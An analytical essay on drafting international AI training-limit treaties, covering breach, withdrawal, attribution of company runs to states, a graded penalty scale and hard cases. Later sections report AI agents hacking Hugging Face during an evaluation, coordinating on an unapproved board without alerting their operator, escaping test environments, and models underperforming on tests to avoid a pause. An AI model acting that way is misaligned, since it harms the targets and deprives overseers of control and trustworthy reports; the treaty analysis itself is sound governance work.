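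A violation can last longer if a treaty bans possession of a model as well as its training. If the treaty prohibits only training, B's violation ends when its training run ends, and B can return to compliance while keeping the finished model. If the treaty also prohibits possession, B remains in violation until it deletes the model, so the other parties can keep up their countermeasures until then. A possession ban would be useful in an AI treaty, although deletion would be hard to confirm. The MIRI agreement's list of penalties does not mention deletion, but the council's power to restrict AI activities may cover it.

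Miotti's text has little detail on most other questions about violations. Parties would report anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They would settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They would establish an agency to verify and enforce the treaty only through later talks. The text includes no penalties. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if it stated which extraordinary events led it to leave.

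Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty that would allow a large training run unless an audit found too much risk. They list provisions but do not draft articles. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, would set a compute threshold. Developers who exceeded it would have to let the institutes examine their models during training. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to ensure its development paused.

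Exceeding the threshold would therefore be lawful. A party would violate this treaty by failing to require the audits or to stop a project that had failed one. Harmless runs could continue, so the treaty would restrict its parties less than a cap would. But it depends on judging whether a system is safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe.

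The proposal is also inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests the developer has to persuade them. But the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If an institute cannot tell either way, the run could apparently continue.

Institutes may also disagree. Security rules may keep an institute from fully examining foreign models, so each would have to recognize the others' results. An American institute would then clear American models, and China would have no procedure for contesting the American institute's decision. The proposal has no clause on violations, withdrawal or duration.

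Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals and describe a penalty that might work better than suspending a treaty. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body certify countries that follow its safety standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that stopped following the standards could then lose part of its market, and the others would not have to loosen their own rules in response.

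### When the limits should end

The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration. Its authors suggest when governments might lift the limits, for example after researchers have built a record of solving AI safety problems over many years, but the articles contain no such condition. Miotti would let the future agency lift the limit once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely.

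Finke covers the subject in more detail and distinguishes relaxing the limits from ending them. When a relaxation condition is met, the parties raise the cap, perhaps from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and the agreement continues. A termination condition ends the agreement for good. Raising the cap far enough would have the same effect, so Finke regards termination as a special case of relaxation.

A good condition, in Finke's view, should meet four criteria, listed here from the most to the least important:

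- Accuracy: it tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to keep the limits in place.
- Sovereignty: it leaves each government a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell when it has been met.
- Precedent: something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

Finke rates seven possible conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
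|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

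These are rough judgments by one researcher. Finke's own text calls the precedent for having no condition low, while the table rates it medium.

Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition with high accuracy, but nobody knows how to define it in a treaty. The parties could, for example, require an AI that resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to break one system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties had used the first test as their condition, they would have raised the cap too early.

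The absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. A period without incidents with today's models is also weak evidence about stronger ones.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement to gain time. During those years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. Extraordinary events would allow any party to leave earlier on four months' notice.

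This is a sensible way to handle a condition that nobody can write yet. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, any party that wants the limits gone can refuse and let the agreement lapse. Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties could decide instead. The parties could also reverse the default, as the Iran deal did with sanctions, so that the cap continues unless they vote to end it.

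### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke's four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data center. Suppose a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center for them. The parties want to be free to train larger models before it catches up. The fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt data center takes 12 months, but one company has finished a large data center in about four. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free to train larger models by the time a very fast builder had finished.

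With 12 months' notice, that party might have to wait eight months longer, enough time for the outsider to complete eight 29-day runs. MIRI would answer that the party should not need to leave, because MIRI's agreement would keep chips away from outsiders and, if that failed, let the parties stop the outsider's project by force. MIRI wants a long notice period because the departing state needs time to remove or disable its own chips while the others watch.

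The choice between four months and twelve therefore depends on whether the parties can stop an outsider. If they can, a departing state loses little security by waiting a year. Otherwise, a party that sees a rival catching up will probably not wait that long, and may break the agreement instead. Finke similarly argues that, in general, a treaty that leaves governments too little freedom makes violations more likely.

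Finke's calculation works only for a high cap. The 10,000 H100s assumed for a run at the example agreement's cap draw only about a hundredth of a gigawatt, so an outsider could probably install them in an existing building in much less than four months. Under the MIRI agreement's lower limit, 1,000 chips would be enough. Finke acknowledges that shorter building times, or reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips, would change the recommendation.

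### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a way to make some violations harder. A government would design its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to follow its instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If B ordered such an agent to set up a run above the cap, the agent would refuse.

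Other parties could then worry less about what B told its agents to do. They would still have to confirm that B's agents had this restriction and that B was not using other agents or human engineers for the forbidden work. The restriction would matter more if AI agents did most of the work of training new models, because B would then lose more by doing without them. The article covers only agents that governments use and leaves private companies' agents for later, although companies conduct most large training runs.

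An agent might also violate the treaty by mistake or exploit a loophole. The article argues that international law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it. Under that rule, B could not escape responsibility by blaming its software. Agents could interpret the treaty using the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal.

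The rules on breach and exit would be especially hard for these agents to apply. Suppose B exceeds the cap and A lawfully suspends the agreement in response. A's agents should then stop refusing to help with large runs. If they accept A's word that B has committed a material breach, A can get their help at any time by falsely accusing B. If they don't accept it, they may hold A to a duty it no longer has. The treaty would need to name a person or body whose notice the agents accept, and whoever held that role would have great power over every party that relied on such agents.

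### What each draft leaves undefined

Where the table has "undefined", the parties would have to rely on general treaty law or negotiate a rule later.

| Proposal | Violations that release other parties | Who finds a violation | How a party leaves | When the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Undefined | The United States and China, by consensus | 12 months' notice, with chips removed or disabled | Undefined |
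| If Anyone Builds It | Undefined | A 15-member council, by majority | 12 months' notice, with chips removed or disabled | Undefined |
| Miotti | Undefined | Undefined | Six months' notice, with reasons | When a future agency has compelling evidence of safety |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Finke | Undefined | Undefined | Four months' notice | After five years, unless the parties agree otherwise |

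## Hard cases for an AI training limit

Treaties bind states, but companies conduct most large training runs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that human-rights law gives AI companies no direct duty to guard against existential dangers. The example agreement gives them no such duty either. If a lab in state B exceeds the cap, the other parties can respond under the agreement only if the run counts as a violation by B.

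### When a company's act counts as its state's

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A ministry or an army unit is part of the state, so a run it conducts is the state's own act, even if the officials disobeyed orders. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a private company's run generally becomes the state's act only if

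- the company was exercising governmental authority that the law had given it;
- it was following the government's instructions, or the government directed or controlled the run; or
- the government acknowledges the run and adopts it as its own.

Control is usually the hardest of these to show. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because it had no proof that the United States controlled the operations in which they occurred. Cheap electricity or a government shareholding would therefore probably not be enough to attribute a lab's training run to the state, but a contract to train a particular model for the army probably would be.

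A state can also become responsible for private conduct afterward by endorsing it. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The court did not treat the attack itself as Iran's act, but it held that the continued occupation became Iran's act after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it. A government that publicly defended a lab's forbidden training run and used the resulting model might similarly become responsible for the run.

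### The duty to prevent a forbidden run

Even if a training run is not the state's own act, the state may be responsible for failing to prevent it. The duty to prevent usually requires due diligence, which means reasonable efforts, not guaranteed success. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship Alabama for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned the British government, which acted too late to stop the ship from leaving. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had not used due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the Alabama and two other ships.

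The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) notes in its commentary that states have faced at least as many claims over omissions as over acts.

The example agreement prohibits a party from conducting "or allowing" a run above the cap. "Allowing" could cover any run the party fails to stop, or only a run it knew or should have known about. The commission's articles don't settle this, because they leave the required degree of fault to each treaty. The first reading is stricter and easier to apply, since other governments can rarely find out how well B supervised its labs. B's efforts to supervise them could then affect how serious the violation is, but not whether there was one.

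Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so a government that never checks its labs commits no violation until one of them exceeds the cap. The parties could close this gap by also requiring each government to license large training runs. The commission gives the example of a treaty that requires a uniform law. A state breaches such a treaty by failing to enact the law, even if no one is harmed.

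Training runs conducted abroad are another hard case. US lawmakers say Chinese AI companies rent computing power in other countries to get around American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). If a company from B rented computers in a small party's data center, it would be unclear whether B or the small party had allowed the run.

### A four-step scale

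The following scale is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It would replace Article 60, so that a party could not suspend the cap because of a late form.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Cure period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | A late or mistaken declaration, or a run up to 5% above the cap, with nothing hidden | Chief inspector | 30 days | Extra inspections |
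| Non-compliance | Any other failure to meet an obligation | Chief inspector, with an appeal to the parties | 7 days | No vote and no imported AI chips until the party complies |
| Material breach | A government's own run above the cap, anyone's run above twice the cap, or non-compliance lasting 30 days | Two-thirds of the other parties, holding two-thirds of their combined chips | 3 days | Each other party may suspend the agreement for itself |
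| General lapse | A quarter of the parties, or holders of a third of the chips, openly exceed the cap for six months | Two-thirds of the complying parties, holding two-thirds of their combined chips | The six months in the trigger | The agreement ends for everyone |

"General lapse" here describes how the parties behave. The agreement itself ends only if the complying parties vote to end it.

### A private lab exceeds the cap by 10% and reports it

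A lab in B planned a run just under the cap, miscounted, and reached 1.1 × 10^25 operations. On 10,000 H100 chips, the excess would take about three days. The chief inspector would find non-compliance because the run exceeded the cap by more than 5%, and B would have seven days to cure it.

The scale is too hard on this lab because a lab that concealed the same excess would be placed on the same step. It is also too generous, since any developer could plan a run at 1.05 × 10^25 operations and call the excess a mistake, which would in effect raise the limit by 5%.

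This violation is unusually easy to repair. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the lab could go back to the last copy from below the cap and delete the later ones. It would lose a few days' work and keep a lawful model. The parties could drop the 5% allowance and write:

If a training run on a party's territory, or by one of its companies abroad, exceeds the cap, that party is in violation. The run counts as a technical fault if it exceeds the cap by less than 20% and the developer reports it within 48 hours, returns to a saved version from below the cap, and deletes all later versions in front of inspectors.

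This would also answer the question about rented computers, because both parties would be responsible. A lab could still abuse the rule by exceeding the cap to see what a larger model can do and then reporting itself, so exceeding the cap again within two years should count as non-compliance.

### A government runs a hidden data center

If B's army secretly trains a model above the cap, the training is easy to attribute to B, and the scale correctly classifies it as a material breach. B could not avoid responsibility by saying that a general had acted without permission.

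The scale works badly if inspectors find the data center before B starts a forbidden training run. At that point B has only failed to register the data center, which is non-compliance, and it can cure this by registering within seven days. B would therefore face very little penalty for hiding a data center, even if the others found it.

Iran did something similar in September 2009, when it told the IAEA about a uranium enrichment plant under construction near Qom only days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it. Iran argued that it did not have to declare the plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. The agency disagreed, but Iran kept the plant and later enriched uranium there.

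Deliberately hiding a large data center should be a material breach by itself. Proving intent would be difficult, but the parties could presume it for data centers above a certain size. A thousand H100s draw about a megawatt, as much as several hundred homes, and a government is unlikely to build that by accident. The accused state would then have to show that it had made an honest mistake. The presumption should be weaker for a private company's hidden data center, because the government may not have known about it.

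### A party refuses an inspection

Refusing an inspection is non-compliance. After seven days B would lose its vote and its chip imports, and after 30 days it would be in material breach. But its training run at ten times the cap takes 29 days, so B could refuse inspectors on the first day and finish the model one day before its refusal became a material breach.

Making every refusal an immediate material breach would be too harsh. A building might contain military secrets unrelated to AI, or A might demand inspections mainly to learn B's methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this with managed access, which lets the host cover equipment and negotiate where inspectors may go. But the convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That is much too long for AI, since 100,000 H100s would pass the cap in about 70 hours.

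The danger comes from computers that keep working while the parties argue, so the agreement could focus on those:

> A party that delays an inspection shall switch off the computers concerned within 24 hours and let inspectors confirm from outside the building that they are off. Keeping them on while refusing entry is a material breach.

Inspectors could check the power lines and cooling equipment without seeing anything secret. B might still use the delay to erase records, so it should also have to preserve them, and missing records should count against it.

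### A run stays under the cap but yields a much stronger model

Suppose a lab in B uses a better algorithm to train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and the model is more capable than any earlier model trained with ten times as many. No step of the scale applies because B has kept its promise, but A now faces the kind of model that the cap was meant to prevent.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws largely assume that more pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, is the way to make models more capable. He saw growing evidence against this assumption as companies turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

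In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, using the company's own loss data. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results.

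*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss is better, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. These figures are a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, but they are weaker evidence against a cap on all training, because the operations used in reinforcement learning would count toward that cap.

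A more worrying disclosure for a compute cap came from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

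The MIRI draft assumes that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a lawful run at the example agreement's cap about 25 months from now would produce a model as capable as the one B could get today from a forbidden run at ten times the cap.

The parties should not call the efficient run a violation, because a state cannot breach an obligation that did not bind it at the time. They could define the cap to cover all training that contributes to a model, and give a capability test a different role:

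> If a model exceeds the agreed level on capability tests, its developer shall pause further training of it, and the parties shall meet within 14 days to decide whether to lower the cap.

Kaplan favors a combination of measures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, he would also test whether models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and place outside auditors in the companies. Any single measure can be manipulated. A developer that wants to avoid a pause could train its model to do badly on the agreed tests, and Kaplan notes that models are getting better at recognizing when they are being evaluated.

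### A company trains on a foreign model's outputs

Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. The US government has accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", and China calls the accusations unfounded. The technique is common, and the dispute is about companies using it without permission.

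A company that breaks an American lab's terms of use by distilling its model violates a contract. The company's government is responsible only if it was involved or had promised to prevent the violation. The example agreement contains no such promise, so distillation below the cap would not appear on the scale.

That omission could matter a great deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Besides distillation, developers can follow by using methods that others have already proved, which saves effort, and by learning secrets through theft, publications and conversation.

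Counting the operations that produce the outputs would not help, because there are too few of them. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so 100 billion tokens take 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the cap. Counting all the operations that went into training the stronger model would make the limit too strict, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI that nearly every new model might be illegal.

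A narrower rule would prohibit training on the outputs of any model that inspectors have found to exceed the cap. This would stop one violation from benefiting developers in other countries, and leave trade negotiators to handle ordinary disputes over permission to use a model's outputs. The Straits Times notes that the two governments would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it. Much of that evidence would be in the accusing company's customer records, so inspectors would need to examine the original records rather than a company summary. Without this check, A could use a commercial complaint as a reason to leave the agreement.

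### AI agents act beyond their instructions across a border

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

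Investigators found that the agents often recognized that the hack was unrelated to their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

If agents from a private lab in A did the same to a company in B, the scale would not apply, because the example agreement has no rule about hacking. Under general law, the attack would not be A's own act, though A might be responsible for supervising the lab badly.

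If A's army had deployed the agents, A could argue that the agents had ignored their orders. That excuse fails for soldiers, but the commission's commentary assumes that an act of state involves "a human being or group", so the rule does not obviously cover software. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the decision to deploy the system as the act that makes the state responsible. It also separates three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Traces in B's computers might prove the first without proving the other two.

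A government could hardly claim now that it did not foresee such an attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The legal excuse of *force majeure* covers an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible, but not if the state helped cause the event or accepted its risk.

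The agents could also break the cap. Suppose they took over computers in a small party and trained a model there with more than 10^25 operations. Under the clause proposed for the private lab, the small party would be a violator because the run happened on its territory, even though it was the victim of the attack. The clause therefore needs an exception:

> If AI agents conduct a run without the permission of the computers' owner, the party where the agents' operator is based is responsible. The party where the computers are located is responsible only if it fails to stop the run within 24 hours of learning of it.

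The operator's deadline should start when it ought to have noticed the run, since agents may not report themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, partly so that they could report incidents. These evaluators might miss a hack that the company's staff had also missed, but their access would make it harder for the company to hide one that someone had noticed.

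Even a well-drafted cap would do little about agents that only steal data or damage computers. McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Governments would need separate rules on testing agents and reporting attacks by them.

### Should every confirmed run above the cap be a material breach?

A simpler rule would treat any confirmed run above the cap as a material breach, whatever its size and whoever conducted it. The argument for it is that the harm cannot be undone, inspectors can confirm the run, and a strict rule deters violations.

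The claim that the harm is irreversible is strongest for a very large run by a government, which may have copied the model before anyone found out. It is much weaker for the lab that exceeded the cap by 10%, reported it and returned to an earlier version. Irreversible harm is also a poor reason to release the other parties from the cap, since a second dangerous model in A would not undo the harm from the first. It is a better reason to penalize B heavily.

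A violation is easier to confirm the further the run exceeds the cap. Suppose inspectors know that B used 10,000 H100s for 29 days, but not how efficiently. The run would be lawful if the chips worked at 30% of their maximum speed (7.5 × 10^24 operations) but illegal at 50% (1.25 × 10^25). For a run at ten times the cap, the inspectors' estimate would exceed the cap at any plausible efficiency. Near the cap, they would need the developer's own records, so most confirmed violations in that range would probably come from developers who had kept honest records or reported themselves.

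A uniform penalty weakens the case for deterrence because it discourages developers from reporting their own violations. If a developer faces the same penalty whether it reports a violation or gets caught, and has an 80% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is 20% lower if it stays silent. To make reporting worthwhile, the penalty after a report must be less than 80% of the penalty after detection. For a small excess that inspectors would find only one time in five, it must be less than 20% of that penalty. A uniform penalty also gives a developer that has just passed the cap little reason to stop there.

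Governments may hesitate to use a severe penalty, too, as Britain, France and Germany did for years before they restored the sanctions on Iran.

The advantage of a single strict line is that it leaves less to negotiate. With a graded scale, a party that exceeded the cap by 30% would argue that the figure was 19%, and sympathetic governments might accept this to avoid a crisis. This is a good reason to keep the strict line for runs that a government conducts or knowingly permits, where accidents are unlikely and an honest report is not the main source of evidence. For private runs, it is better to start with a lower step and move up if the developer hid the run or the government failed to act.

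### Whether deleting the model is a cure

The three-day cure period for a material breach makes sense only if B can still put things right. B can stop a run in progress, but if the agreement bans only training, B has nothing left to stop once the run ends. The law of state responsibility also requires a violator to restore the earlier situation as far as possible, which for B would mean deleting the model.

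Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. That may be enough from a company that fears prosecution, but A would not accept a sworn statement from B about a model that could change the balance of power.

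Copies of a model are easy to hide. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Three H100s have enough memory to run it. Inspectors could watch B erase every known copy and search the records for others, but they could not prove that no copy remained. They could make a hidden copy less useful by checking that B's large data centers were not running it for millions of users.

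Know-how is even harder to remove. B's engineers would remember which methods worked and which failed, and could repeat the run faster if the agreement ended. Other governments can sometimes accept this, as they did with South Africa. It dismantled its six atomic bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and inspectors later compared its production records with the uranium it still had. Its scientists still knew how to build a bomb, but could not build one quickly without the material. B, by contrast, would keep its chips, so its know-how would be more useful than South Africa's was.

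Deletion is therefore a reasonable cure for the lab that reported a small excess within 48 hours, because it has had little time to copy the model or learn from it. For a secret government run that ended months ago, deletion can reduce the harm but should not restore B to full membership by itself. The parties could also try to cancel the advantage that remains:

> After a material breach, a party returns to compliance when it has deleted the model under inspection and, for six months, kept switched off at least as many chips as it used for the training run.

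The six months are a guess, since nobody can measure exactly how much B learned. The shutdown would help only if B's lead was temporary and B still wanted to be a member.
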